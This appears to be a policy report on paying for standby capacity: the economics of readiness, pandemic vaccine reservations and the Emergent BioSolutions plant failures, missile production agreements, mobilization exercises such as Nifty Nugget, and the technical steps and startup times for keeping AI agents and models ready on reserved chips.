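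In an example with invented numbers, an emergency has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $60 billion without standby capacity or $40 billion with it. The capacity is then worth up to 2% of the $20 billion difference, or $400 million a year. If the capacity costs $200 million a year, it is a good purchase as long as the annual chance of the emergency is above 1%.

This assumes that the capacity works. If it works with probability *q* and otherwise does nothing, the test becomes

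c < pq(L0 − L1)

A buyer can often save money by paying for less training, maintenance and practice, but this lowers *q*. The cheapest option in the table is the only one that loses money.

| Yearly spending on readiness | Chance it works | Expected yearly saving | Net yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 90% | $360 million | $160 million |
| $100 million | 50% | $200 million | $100 million |
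| $20 million | 4% | $16 million | −$4 million |

Failure can also leave the buyer worse off than if it had never bought the capacity, because it may have neglected the alternatives. If that adds a loss *D*, the test is

c < p[q(L0 − L1) − (1 − q)D]

If *D* is $5 billion, the $100 million option saves $150 million a year instead of $200 million, and the $20 million option does harm on average even if it is free.

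### What economists think advance vaccine capacity is worth

Glennerster and colleagues applied a fuller version of this test to a worldwide programme designed to be able to vaccinate 70% of the world's people within six months. The programme would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would add capacity for 24 billion courses of vaccine a year. Glennerster, Che and colleagues give this figure as 24 billion doses, which would be 12 billion two-dose courses.

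The programme needs much more capacity than the number of people alone would require, because nobody knows in advance which vaccines will succeed. The economists assume that only 30% of the capacity is already set up for a successful vaccine when regulators approve it. They assume another 40% can switch to one after two months for mRNA vaccines or six months for other types, and the remaining 30% is useless in that pandemic.

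One estimate puts the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1% a year. It is based on how common large epidemics have been compared with small ones since 1600, and on how often epidemics of any size have occurred in the last 20 years. Other researchers, whom Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite, expect a pandemic that severe at least every 50 years.

The economists compared the programme with waiting for the next significant pandemic and then building capacity as fast as possible, including factories for vaccines that regulators haven't yet approved. The table gives present values up to and including that pandemic.

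| Billions of 2021 dollars | With advance capacity | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, after rental income | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Expected benefit | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The benefit comes mainly from reaching 70% of people about seven months sooner. In the terms of the simpler test, the programme would cost about $2 billion more a year than waiting and prevent about $30 billion a year in expected losses. (This conversion uses a 1.5% yearly chance of a pandemic at least half as severe as COVID-19, which follows from the economists' formula.)

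The result holds under large changes in most of the assumptions. Halving the chance of a pandemic reduces the net gain to $293 billion, and the chance would have to be 20 times lower for waiting to be the better choice. Deaths account for 73% of expected pandemic losses, but the programme would pay for itself even if the economists assigned no value to the lives it saved.

One of the two assumptions that favour the programme is that a pandemic ends once 70% of people are vaccinated. This did not happen with COVID-19, as Glennerster, Che and colleagues acknowledge, although the vaccines saved millions of lives. The economists partly allow for such disappointments by halving the benefits of vaccination throughout.

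The other is that factory owners recover 70% of their costs by renting out the capacity in normal times. If they recovered nothing, the same formula would give an expected cost of about $150 billion instead of $50 billion. The net gain would still be about $400 billion.

The programme is more vulnerable to factories that don't work. The model allows for vaccines that fail in trials but has no separate term for a plant that can't make a good vaccine. With no rental income, the extra capacity would need a little over a one-in-four chance of working when called on. Even that may be hard to achieve, since none of the three standby sites that the United States set up in 2012 met its production goal in 2020.

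Extra capacity also doesn't help when something else is delaying the response. Glennerster and colleagues argue that scaling up production took most of the two years needed to produce enough COVID-19 vaccine for 70% of the world. In the Bundibugyo epidemic, by contrast, hundreds of thousands of doses were ready months before the efficacy trial. Their case for extra capacity therefore applies to pandemics in which billions of people need vaccines, and is much weaker for regional outbreaks.

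A country that builds capacity in advance also helps others, because it competes less for supplies during the pandemic and can export once it has vaccinated its own people. Each country is therefore tempted to let others pay. But the economists estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion and Brazil $15 billion by building its own share alone, so neither has to wait for a global agreement.

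### Four ways to pay

Governments use four main types of contract, often in combination. An availability fee is the simplest kind of reservation contract.

| Contract | What the buyer pays for | What gives the buyer the output | Who bears a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability fee | Upkeep, trained staff and the right to use the capacity | An emergency decision and a purchase order | The buyer, who loses time and past fees; the supplier may lose future fees |
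| Guaranteed orders | Finished goods over several years | Regular deliveries, with extra orders for a surge | The supplier if payment depends on delivery, though the buyer still lacks the goods |
| Shared factory investment | Part of the construction cost | A right to call on the factory, usually with a further order | Both investors |
| Commercial use with emergency priority | Little or nothing in normal times | A right to displace other customers | The buyer if the factory fails; displaced customers if it works |

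Commercial use looks cheapest, since other customers pay to keep the staff in practice. But those customers know they could lose their place in an emergency, so they may go elsewhere or ask for a discount. The US government can create this risk even without a reservation contract, because the Defense Production Act lets it put its own orders first.

Glennerster and colleagues recommend buying capacity rather than a promise of future doses. A supplier that has promised doses can fulfil the contract slowly with the factories it already has, which pushes other countries further back in the queue. A contract for additional capacity makes the whole queue move faster. The buyer then has to check that the capacity works and is up to date. As one way to do this, the economists suggest encouraging the factory to make other vaccines in normal times.

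For use during an emergency, Glennerster, Che and colleagues favour directly paying most of the cost of capacity built before a vaccine is known to work, and promising to buy the output at a good price. The supplier then risks some of its own money but isn't ruined if the vaccine fails. The United States used such contracts for COVID-19 vaccines, and Gavi's guarantee for Bundibugyo vaccines had a similar purpose.

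### Emergent BioSolutions and the American standby sites

The United States made an effective vaccine during the 2009 influenza pandemic, but the virus had spread through the population before the vaccine was widely available. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded by funding three standby manufacturing sites. Emergent BioSolutions ran one in Baltimore, Texas A&M University ran another, and the third, in North Carolina, later belonged to the vaccine company CSL Seqirus.

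HHS's *Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing* (2012) describes the terms of the Baltimore contract. HHS would invest $163 million over eight years, and Emergent would pay 31% of the construction costs. In an influenza pandemic, the company had to deliver its first doses within 12 weeks and at least 50 million within four months. The contract covered building the plant, but "warm base maintenance", the work of keeping it ready, was an option HHS could order later.

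HHS ordered very little. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the three sites received about $400 million for construction, training and other preparations, but before COVID-19 HHS spent an average of only about $4 million a year on production work and other services from them. Officials at BARDA, the HHS agency in charge, and at one of the sites said that keeping one site ready cost $30 million to $60 million a year. By that estimate, HHS was spending less than 5% of what the three sites needed.

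BARDA had expected other manufacturers to provide the rest of the work. They were reluctant because the government might force them out in an emergency and the sites had no record of making approved products. In 2018 a review found that two sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. CSL Seqirus left the programme that year.

The lack of money also made the sites harder to assess. BARDA officials told GAO that they avoided formally declaring sites ready to provide development services because doing so would have obliged the agency to pay fees it couldn't afford. They also found it hard to judge a factory that wasn't making anything. The officials had asked for money to sustain the sites, but HHS did not include the funding in its budgets for 2018 to 2020.

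When COVID-19 arrived, the government paid to reserve Emergent's Baltimore plant for the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the congressional Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes how in April 2020 BARDA's reviewers found a "failure of quality systems" at the plant and FDA inspectors found that employees lacked training for their jobs. On 24 May the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract anyway, which required the company to keep its reserved capacity ready for production to FDA standards.

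Emergent's managers knew about the problems. In June, its head of manufacturing wrote to a colleague that "room to improve" was "a huge understatement" for the company's quality systems, and that he had been warning senior executives for a few years. The company began commercial production in July without fixing everything. It hired temporary workers, most of whom had little or no pharmaceutical experience.

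That autumn, microbes contaminated batches of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and AstraZeneca's staff concluded that poor cleaning was partly the cause. In February 2021, Emergent employees removed labels marking suspect Johnson & Johnson batches just before an FDA visit. In March, the company told HHS that it had contaminated one vaccine with material from the other, and production stopped from April to July.

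The plant kept failing after it reopened. A follow-up statement by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) reported the loss of another 135 million doses that Emergent had made between August 2021 and February 2022. In total, about 525 million doses were lost:

| Reason | Doses |
|---|---|
| Poor quality control, late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 million |
| Expired in quarantine | 60 million |
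| Quality failures after production resumed, reported in May 2022 | 90 million |
| Further rejections, reported in August 2022 | 135 million |

The FDA released more than 180 million doses that Emergent had made before the halt, so the government did not ask for its earlier payments back when it ended the contract in November 2021. The congressional investigators put those payments at $330 million, while GAO counts $506 million paid to reserve the plant in 2020 and 2021. Taxpayers bore most of the government's loss by either count, although the contract had made Emergent responsible for readiness.

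### Would more money have prevented the failure?

BARDA officials blame much of it on the idle years. A busy plant would already have had experienced workers and tested procedures, whereas the standby sites had to train workers and test procedures while making pandemic vaccines. At $30 million to $60 million a year, keeping the Baltimore plant ready for eight years would have cost $240 million to $480 million, which is close to what the government paid for the plant in 2020 and 2021.

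These officials had wanted a larger budget, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage of money. The later failures suggest that the shortage was only part of the problem. By August 2021, Emergent had received hundreds of millions of dollars, daily attention from BARDA and detailed criticism from the FDA, yet still went on to make 135 million unusable doses. Managers who ignored warnings for years might also have wasted a readiness fee.

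Regular production would at least have exposed the weaknesses sooner. If a customer had received contaminated batches in 2016, they could have told BARDA that the plant wasn't ready, and BARDA would have had years to repair it or find another. In 2020 there were warnings, but they didn't reach everyone who needed them. Robert Kadlec, who led preparedness at HHS, told the congressional investigators that he hadn't known about the regulators' findings when BARDA awarded the contract.

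HHS decided to replace the programme with a consortium of companies because it expected large manufacturers to keep their workers in practice through ordinary business. The consortium was meant to be able to make enough vaccine for the whole US population within 130 days of a threat being identified. In 2023, GAO found that the new programme had no dedicated funding and that BARDA had only half the contracting staff it needed. Unless that changed, the new programme would start with the same weakness as the old one.

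### Vaccine reservations in Europe

The European Union paid companies that already made vaccines or similar products to reserve capacity. In 2022 the European Commission (2022) invited bids for a network called EU FAB, with an overall budget of €160 million. Contracts followed in June 2023, as described in *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response to future* (2023) by HaDEA, the EU agency that manages health funding. The contracts reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year, or about €0.49 of the budget per dose of yearly capacity.

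The network covers three kinds of vaccine. Pfizer provides mRNA capacity in Ireland and Belgium, Bilthoven Biologicals provides viral-vector capacity in the Netherlands, and three Spanish companies provide protein-vaccine capacity. This gives the EU some protection if one technology doesn't work against a new virus, but it also means some of the 325 million doses may be of the wrong kind.

Between emergencies, the companies must keep their facilities up to date, train their staff and monitor their supply chains, storing materials where necessary. In an emergency, the Commission decides whether to buy vaccines and activate the network. The purchase contracts, not the reservation fee, pay for the doses and set the delivery deadlines.

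EU FAB is small compared with what Glennerster and colleagues propose. At two doses each, its 325 million doses a year would cover about 160 million people, a little over a third of the EU's population. But the companies would not be Europe's only suppliers, and a smaller reservation with working factories may be worth more than a larger one without them. In 2026 the European Commission planned to extend the approach to protective equipment through a pilot called EU FAB+.

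In 2022 Germany signed its own contracts with five manufacturers to maintain production capacity for several kinds of vaccine. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite these contracts as an example of paying to keep an option open. They were still in force in December 2025, when the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2025), the German agency that manages them, discussed with EU officials how the German and European contracts might work together. Without coordination, two governments could count on the same scarce materials or staff.

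Britain relies more on ordinary purchases. It signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna in December 2022, under which the company built an mRNA factory at Harwell in Oxfordshire. The health service buys vaccines from Moderna in normal years, and the factory is meant to make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. Regular production should keep the workers in practice, which never happened at the Baltimore plant. The disadvantage is that Britain depends on one company and one technology, whereas the EU and Germany have spread their reservations over several.

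None of these European arrangements has yet faced a test like the one Emergent failed in 2020. Glennerster, Che and colleagues suggest that buyers order routine vaccines from each reserved factory in turn, which can give some evidence of its readiness before an emergency. They also propose subsidising mRNA vaccines against seasonal flu, so that manufacturers replace egg-based production, which is hard to expand, with lines that can switch to a new virus.

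### Reserved capacity and guaranteed orders for weapons

The EU has begun to apply availability payments to weapons too. Its European Defence Industry Programme, a regulation adopted in December 2025, lets it support "ever-warm" facilities, where manufacturers reserve production capacity and keep it ready for a surge. The programme has €1.5 billion for 2025 to 2027, which must also pay for joint purchasing, other industrial projects and support for Ukraine's arms industry. The American shell plant in Mesquite alone cost $469 million, so the EU can't build or reserve many large factories with this money.

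An availability payment suits weapons that a country wants to be able to make but doesn't need to buy every year. It could have helped keep the Stinger's test equipment and some of its workers in place after the Army stopped ordering missiles. But a fee for an idle assembly line would not keep the rocket motor supplier in business. The buyer would also have to pay the important suppliers or order a few missiles each year.

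The United States mostly uses guaranteed orders. In early 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with missile manufacturers for up to seven years:

| Missile | Output before the agreement (a year) | Target (a year) |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | About 600 | 2,000 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 |
| Tomahawk | Far below the target | More than 1,000 |

Long agreements matter because a company can't recover the cost of a new factory from one year's orders. With a long agreement, it can also offer its suppliers longer contracts, which gives them a reason to expand. Before 2022, growing orders had already encouraged Lockheed Martin to expand its PAC-3 factory without a separate readiness fee.

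The agreements set out what the Pentagon intends to buy, but it can't guarantee all of this money itself, because Congress normally appropriates funds one year at a time. If manufacturers doubt that Congress will fund each year's missiles, they may hire and build more slowly than the targets require. A binding multiyear contract reduces that doubt, because the government usually owes the company compensation for cancelling.

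A buyer that guarantees orders gets missiles as well as readiness, so standby costs it only what it spends on missiles it would not otherwise have bought. That cost is low while the United States is rebuilding its stocks after the war with Iran, because it wants nearly every missile the factories can make.

The cost will rise once the stocks are full. Replacing old missiles in the stock that Ruhe and Cicurel propose would use only about a tenth of the planned PAC-3 output. Unless foreign buyers took all the rest, the Pentagon would have to buy missiles it doesn't need, pay Lockheed Martin to keep part of the factory idle, or let the workers go.

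## Mobilization plans and exercises

A government that has paid for spare capacity still has to decide which factory makes what, who supplies the parts and whose order goes first. Officials write mobilization plans to settle as many of these questions as possible beforehand, because leaving them until the emergency lengthens the decision step.

### What a plan contains

Planners first estimate how much of each item the country would need, and when. *Connecting the Kill Chain to the Supply Chain* (McGrath, Matlik and Pinon Fischer, 2026) describes a method for this from a working group of the National Defense Industrial Association, an American trade body. Planners choose a war scenario and specify the aircraft, the number of flights and the threats they face. A computer then simulates the war event by event, counting each missile fired, part broken and repair completed, to calculate the demand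 for every item over time. Planners then compare this demand with stocks and current production to find the gap that industry would have to fill.

Planners then name producers for the items they need. A factory that has never made an item needs drawings and technical data. The original manufacturer may own these, so someone has to arrange a licence. The government's own copies are often out of date. Planners also have to identify long-lead items early enough for someone to store them.

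The rest of the plan lists the legal powers that officials can use, the events that should trigger them, and an order of priority for when two programmes need the same part. McGrath and colleagues call the prepared actions "switches", one of which might be a contract option that raises a factory's production rate. Triggers are hard to choose because waiting for certainty loses the time the plan was meant to save, but acting on every warning means paying for surges that nobody needs.

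### Why a surge needs its own plan

American factories made about three million cars in 1941 and only 139 more during the rest of the Second World War, because the car makers had switched to guns, tanks and aircraft engines. Defence took about 40% of GDP, compared with around 3.5% today. Mobilizing on that scale takes years and requires a government to allocate materials and labour across the whole economy. In the First World War, the United States built up production within two years, but most of the equipment came too late for its troops, who fought with heavy weapons from their European allies.

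A surge needs far less than full mobilization. Officials can act mostly through contracts, paying for extra shifts, new staff and test equipment, and helping suppliers expand. McGrath and colleagues expect stocks would have to last the first 60 to 90 days of a major war, after which most items would need higher production. Loidolt sees a surge as either the whole response to a long crisis or a bridge to full mobilization.

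A government that has only a mobilization plan may be unable to use it when it needs a surge. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States wanted more missiles, but it was not at war and so had no reason to convert car factories. The legal powers can also be unavailable, as American officials found in 1978.

### Nifty Nugget, 1978

That October, the Pentagon began Nifty Nugget, its first full-scale simulated mobilization in many years. For 21 days, 24 military commands and 30 civilian agencies practiced reinforcing American forces in Europe after a surprise attack by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. They worked on paper and computers and moved no troops. According to a 1983 article in Air Force Magazine, they had to send about 400,000 men and 350,000 tons of ammunition, along with heavy weapons and medical supplies. Much of this never arrived, and they lost the simulated war.

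A shortage of transport aircraft was a major reason. Air Force officials said afterwards that flying all the largest equipment to Europe would have taken perhaps ten times as many C-5As as the 77 they had. Together, the plans for different regions required many more aircraft than existed.

The shortage of medical care in Europe also made the ammunition shortage worse. Aircraft had to fly many of the wounded home, and for every three evacuation flights, another aircraft had to carry the medical kits back to Europe, which left less room for ammunition. At the same time, nearly a million American civilians were fleeing Europe and landing at air bases that were already overloaded. Planners who studied ammunition, hospitals and evacuation separately could easily have missed these connections.

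The Pentagon's 1980 review found that officials couldn't use their emergency powers unless the president declared a national emergency. No document listed all their options, and there was no register of people to draft.

Petite Nugget, a smaller exercise held just before, looked at industry. (NBR's *The Indispensable Role of Exercises in National Preparedness* says it lasted one day, while Air Force Magazine reports that it lasted a week.) The Pentagon concluded that industry probably couldn't supply additional equipment in the early months of a war that began with little warning, and that changing this would require a lot of peacetime spending.

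Several reforms followed. The Pentagon created a Joint Deployment Agency to combine the schedules of its three transport organisations. Congress let the president call up 100,000 reservists instead of 50,000 before declaring an emergency, and the government brought back draft registration. The new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was told to help write the first federal master mobilization plan in more than 20 years. The Pentagon also decided to hold a mobilization exercise every two years.

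Some of this might have happened anyway, because in 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Iranian militants took American hostages in Tehran. Air Force officers also had a reason to praise the exercise, which had helped them win money for transport aircraft. One told the magazine that it "gave us great political leverage". The Joint Deployment Agency is better evidence that the exercise mattered, because the agency dealt with a specific failure the players had run into.

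### Proud Saber 83

The next exercise, Proud Spirit in 1980, was easier. Its organisers assumed that most American civilians had already left Europe and simulated a crisis without any fighting, so the results are hard to compare with those of 1978. But the players found a new problem when commanders sent a military computer so many questions about their units that it put the questions in a queue, and technicians took 12 hours to retrieve them.

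In November 1982 the Pentagon simulated a global crisis for ten days, in an exercise that the official report calls Proud Saber 83 and Air Force Magazine calls Proud Saber 82. This time the armed services also moved real people and equipment. In Oklahoma, the Army drove more than 600 troops with their howitzers and missile launchers to an air base and had everything aboard 32 aircraft within 36 hours. Elsewhere, Air Force teams practised on 14 old fighters deliberately damaged with gunfire.

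Officials reported large improvements in assembling reserve units, but the industrial results were much worse. The official report, which Loidolt quotes, concluded that a six-month surge "would yield only a negligible increase in production". Some components took too long to obtain, specialised equipment was scarce, and the parts that limited the rate of production often came from a single subcontractor.

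Officials had reached much the same conclusion after Petite Nugget four years earlier. The Pentagon could order changes to its own transport schedules, but to get metal castings sooner, it had to persuade Congress to spend money and private companies to change what they bought.

In the 1984 budget, the Reagan administration asked Congress to fund a "rolling inventory" of long-lead parts for some weapons. Suppose a missile maker uses 100 castings a year. It would buy 200 in the first year and 100 a year after that, using the oldest first. In the last year of production, it would buy none and use up the reserve. It would buy no more castings in total than it otherwise would, but until that last year it would have an extra year's supply if war broke out. The main cost would be the money tied up in the reserve. The cost stays that low only if production continues as planned, because a redesign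 or cancellation could make the stored parts worthless.

### Signing up producers in advance

During the Cold War, the Pentagon made wartime production plans with individual companies. The companies estimated how much they could make in an emergency, and the armed services could use the estimates to look for shortages.

GAO's *Restructuring Needed of Department of Defense Program for Planning with Private Industry* (1977) found that the estimates were generally unreliable and that the services did little about the production problems they revealed. In 1981, GAO reported that the programme was still ineffective despite repeated study and had not improved significantly since 1977. GAO's *Overview of the Status of the Defense Industrial Base* (1985) was more positive, crediting the Pentagon with recent steps to improve its planning.

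A company's estimate goes out of date whenever a supplier closes or skilled workers leave. Companies probably saw little reason to revise figures that nobody acted on. In 1981, GAO recommended planning for fewer items, or planning in depth for only a few vital ones and using broader studies of key industries to find other problems. Loidolt gives similar advice 45 years later, suggesting that the Pentagon could start with the 14 munitions its Munitions Acceleration Council has already chosen. A short list is easier to keep current, but it may leave out something that the next war uses up.

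### American tools in 2026

Some of the tools for a surge exist, while others are still proposals.

| Tool | What it allows | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | The government's order goes ahead of other customers' | Available under the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew |
| Surge clauses | The buyer can speed up production or delivery under an existing contract | Loidolt wants them to become routine |
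| Long-lead parts without an end product | The military can store parts before it orders the weapon | Loidolt wants Congress to authorise this |
| Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network | Commercial factories switch to military production | Funded for 2026, with plans still in development in April |
| Joint mobilization and sustainment readiness study | Officials test the whole system, as in Nifty Nugget | Required by the 2026 defence authorisation act |

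The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the government to issue priority orders and, according to GAO, to lend or invest money to expand production. It also allows voluntary agreements with industry. McGrath and colleagues report that these agreements have fallen into disuse but could help with planning. In December 2025, Loidolt listed efforts to get Congress to renew the Act among the important steps towards a better surge.

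A priority order helps only if there is another customer to displace. It can move a missile maker ahead of a car company in the queue for chips. It helps much less with solid rocket motors, which have almost no civilian buyers, so putting one missile first usually delays another. Officials also need to know which orders they have already prioritized, but GAO found that agencies had trouble tracking their priority contracts during COVID-19.

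The 1991 Gulf War provides little evidence of how well American industry could surge. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Industrial Base at War*, the war ended after 42 days of combat, before industry had to mobilize, and there was considerable confusion about how much production had surged.

Loidolt's proposal to store long-lead parts without an end product would go further than the rolling inventory of the 1980s. A rolling inventory works only for a weapon in production, whose factory will eventually use the parts. The proposal could also help a cold production line like the Stinger's, but the parts are wasted if nobody reorders the weapon.

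The Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network is a new attempt to sign up commercial manufacturers in advance. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to remain able to switch quickly to military work. Congress provided $177 million for 2026, less than half of what the Army spent on the shell plant in Mesquite. An Air Force programme provides some evidence that such a switch can work. A supplier made a circuit card for the F-22 fighter on a commercial car-parts line, and reported that two shifts at its plant could produce all the cards the aircraft would ever need. However, circuit cards are much better suited to a car-parts factory than rocket motors would be.

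It is also unclear who would run a wider mobilization. The trade association's working group couldn't tell who in government was responsible for planning one across the whole economy. According to a statement at a recent Senate hearing, the Pentagon rarely coordinates with the Commerce Department or FEMA, although it would need both.

The new readiness study could help settle this. The act requires the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to model it on Nifty Nugget. Katherine Kuzminski, who briefed the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2024 on the value of such exercises, told Military Times (2025) that the headline from 1978 was "total failure" but that Nifty Nugget had not failed as an exercise. Kuzminski's report recommended a full-scale exercise every two years. Repetition matters because a single study can't show whether anyone later removed any bottleneck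 it finds.

### Making a real component

More exercises on paper may add little. McGrath and colleagues count over 100 logistics war games and exercises since 2019 that exposed the same weaknesses, and find that the results have not changed budgets or plans. Loidolt wants Congress to create a fund for fixing the bottlenecks that exercises reveal, and wants companies to take part in the exercises, either as players or as judges of whether a proposed increase in production is feasible.

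A more ambitious option, in Loidolt's view, is to choose a munition or component and make it at an accelerated pace. The Pentagon could also test the Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network every year. These exercises would test whether a factory can do what its owner expects, which players in a tabletop game have to assume. A tabletop game would have counted on the Mesquite plant for its planned 30,000 shell bodies a month.

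The test has to outlast the stored materials to show whether suppliers can deliver more. Suppose a factory makes 40 rocket motors a month, receives enough materials each month for 40, and has enough in store for another 120. If it doubles production to 80 a month, the store lasts three months. A three-month test would show whether the factory had enough workers and machines, but it would succeed even if the suppliers couldn't deliver anything extra, because the shortage would begin only in the fourth month.

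One objection is that the Pentagon would have to pay for overtime and extra staff, and that rushing one component could delay others that share its suppliers. But the military could use the motors and order fewer later, so the net cost would be less than the bill. Loidolt defends surge tools in general as an insurance policy. If working capacity would save an average of $400 million a year, as in the earlier example of standby capacity, then a test that raised the chance of it working by ten percentage points would be worth $40 million a year. The test would raise that chance only if someone fixed the problems it revealed.

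Another objection is that a failed test could show an adversary where the United States is weak. Officials can classify the results, but a production test involves many workers and suppliers, so the results could still leak. Nifty Nugget's failures reached the press while its details were still secret. The danger is greatest for a part that has only one supplier and would take years to replace. For most parts, an adversary would probably learn less than the Pentagon would, since American budget documents already reveal production rates and delivery times.

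Companies may also have a reason to hide problems if they could lose a contract over a poor result. General David Jones, who chaired the Joint Chiefs during Nifty Nugget, thought the "no-fault" climate, in which nobody lost their job for failing, had helped the participants learn. A production test would need similar protection for suppliers that report bottlenecks.

### What health and defence planners could share

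Armed forces own aircraft, laboratories and vaccine research centres that would be useful in an epidemic, but health agencies often have no standing agreement to use them. Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, tried to identify which capabilities armed forces and health agencies should prepare together. CEPI commissioned the study from RAND Europe and Brown University's Pandemic Center. The researchers reviewed published documents and interviewed 11 experts. In June 2026, they also ran an exercise in Kuala Lumpur in which senior health and defence officials worked through a fictional outbreak and spent a limited number of tokens on possible capabilities.

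The study proposes eight shared priorities:

| Priority | What planners would arrange beforehand |
|---|---|
| Money for development and manufacturing | Who pays for trials and at-risk manufacture, and who bears the losses |
| Early warning and rapid tests | How military and civilian laboratories develop and deploy tests together |
| Treatments | Joint development of antivirals and antibodies |
| Emergency authorisation | When one trusted regulator's decision lets others shorten their reviews |
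| Logistics and mutual support | When armed forces lend transport and medical staff, and when civilian hospitals help them in return |
| Biosafety and biosecurity | How to move and study dangerous samples |
| Allocation and public trust | How to divide scarce doses between soldiers and civilians, and how to counter false information |
| High-containment laboratories | Who can use them, and how both sides assess a new pathogen |

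Defence and health officials both ranked money highest. On early warning, defence officials were more interested in new technology, such as AI that tracks how pathogens evolve, while health officials wanted practical arrangements for testing. Neither group gave high priority to sharing pathogen data in near real time, because some participants doubted that governments would do it in the current political climate. Defence officials also doubted that they could transfer military vaccine technology to civilian developers, given export controls and secrecy rules.

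The list therefore favours measures that can work without much trust between governments. These may be the easiest to agree on, but they wouldn't necessarily save the most time. In the Bundibugyo epidemic, the unfinished trial protocol was a more obvious cause of delay than a shortage of money.

CEPI also has a financial interest in the conclusion that defence ministries should help pay for vaccines, because it is still raising money for its next strategy and defence budgets are growing. Defence officials in the exercise supported that conclusion, but the organisers had chosen the participants and written the options. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues present the results as indicative and note that they couldn't assess classified capabilities.

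The study recommends testing the agreements in realistic exercises. CEPI plans drills and simulations for its own networks, especially in low- and middle-income countries, and held a tabletop exercise in Seoul on 5 February 2026. A tabletop exercise could easily miss delays like those in moving blood samples across borders during the Bundibugyo epidemic, because the players can assume that a sample will arrive. Sending a harmless sample along the same route would be a cheap way to check for such delays.

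## Starting a standby AI capability: models, software and computing power

A government that wanted to hold autonomous AI agents in reserve would need a trained model, perhaps some further training for the defensive task, software that lets the model act, and enough chips to run many agents at once. It could prepare most of this long before an emergency, but the chips are harder to keep ready because paying customers want to use them in the meantime.

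### What to finish before the emergency

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets during training. On its own, a language model only turns one text into another. To make an agent, programmers connect the model to tools, such as a program that searches network logs, and feed the results back to it. They also give it a memory for notes, and permissions that limit what it may change.

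| Part | Before the emergency | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Train and test it, and store copies close to the chips | Load it |
| Further training | Train it on past attacks, and prepare to train it again | Train it on the new attack, if necessary |
| Tools, memory and permissions | Write the tools and agree the permissions | Add details of the attack and the affected systems |
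| Chips | Buy or reserve them, and install the software that runs the model | Clear off other users' work and start the agents |

Further training could be the slowest step if the emergency requires it. Katherine Carroll (2026), in *US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*, suggests that access to more chips could let the military retrain an important model in days instead of weeks. Operators can often avoid retraining by describing a new attack in the agent's instructions, which takes minutes, but this works only if the model already has the skills it needs.

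Distributing a retrained model is quick by comparison. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a system that sent new weights for a trillion-parameter model to 128 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, in 1.3 seconds. *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports cutting the time for a similar update from 53 seconds to seven. In both cases, the training chips and the receiving chips were already running on the same fast network.

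### Why copying a model is unlike making a missile

A data centre can copy a finished model at almost no cost, whereas a missile factory needs new materials and labour for every missile. One loaded copy of the model can also serve many agents at once. The number of agents therefore depends on how many chips are available.

The time to load a model from storage is roughly the model's size divided by the read speed. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At 10 gigabytes a second, it loads in 100 seconds.

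A thousand servers that each read from their own disk also finish in 100 seconds. But if they all read from one central store that can supply only 10 gigabytes a second in total, they need 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. The central store is a bottleneck, like the rocket motor plant that supplies several missile lines. Keeping a copy of the model on every server avoids this cheaply.

Servers can also pass the model along a line, each copying from the one before. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FlashBoot* with a model already running on one server. The transfer took 2.1 seconds when eight other servers copied directly from the first, and 0.3 seconds when they passed the model along.

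### How long large models take to start

In a cold start, nothing is running and the model is still in storage. In a warm start, operators have done some of the work in advance.

Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It takes up 805 gigabytes, because most of its parameters need about half a byte each. At 10 gigabytes a second it should load in 81 seconds. Two existing loading programs took 73 and 117 seconds.

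That match is partly coincidence. Even with the files already in the server's main memory, the programs took 46 and 67 seconds because they moved tens of thousands of small pieces separately. The hardware could have moved the data to the GPUs in just over one second. When Zhu and colleagues arranged the weights as one block and read them into memory beforehand, the remaining step took 2.1 seconds.

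Loading a model is only part of starting it. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the whole startup process, which took about 50 seconds for models with under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. Once a model was running, it began to answer in less than a second.

For small models, loading is a minor part of the delay. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* that it took up only 5–11% of a cold start. In one 74-second start, loading took seven seconds and compiling the model (translating it into efficient instructions for the chip) took 24. Starting programs and working out how much memory they could use took most of the rest.

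Operators can do nearly all of this work once or early, because it either gives the same result on every compatible server or doesn't depend on the model. Kim and colleagues did this and cut the total startup time to between 11 and 21 seconds.

| What the researchers timed | Model size (parameters) | Cold | Prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole start (Kim and colleagues) | 1–14 billion | 57–85 seconds | 11–21 seconds |
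| Whole start (Yuan and colleagues) | Over 400 billion | About 300 seconds | Under 1 second if already running |
| Loading only (Zhu and colleagues) | 1.6 trillion | 73–117 seconds | 2.1 seconds from memory |

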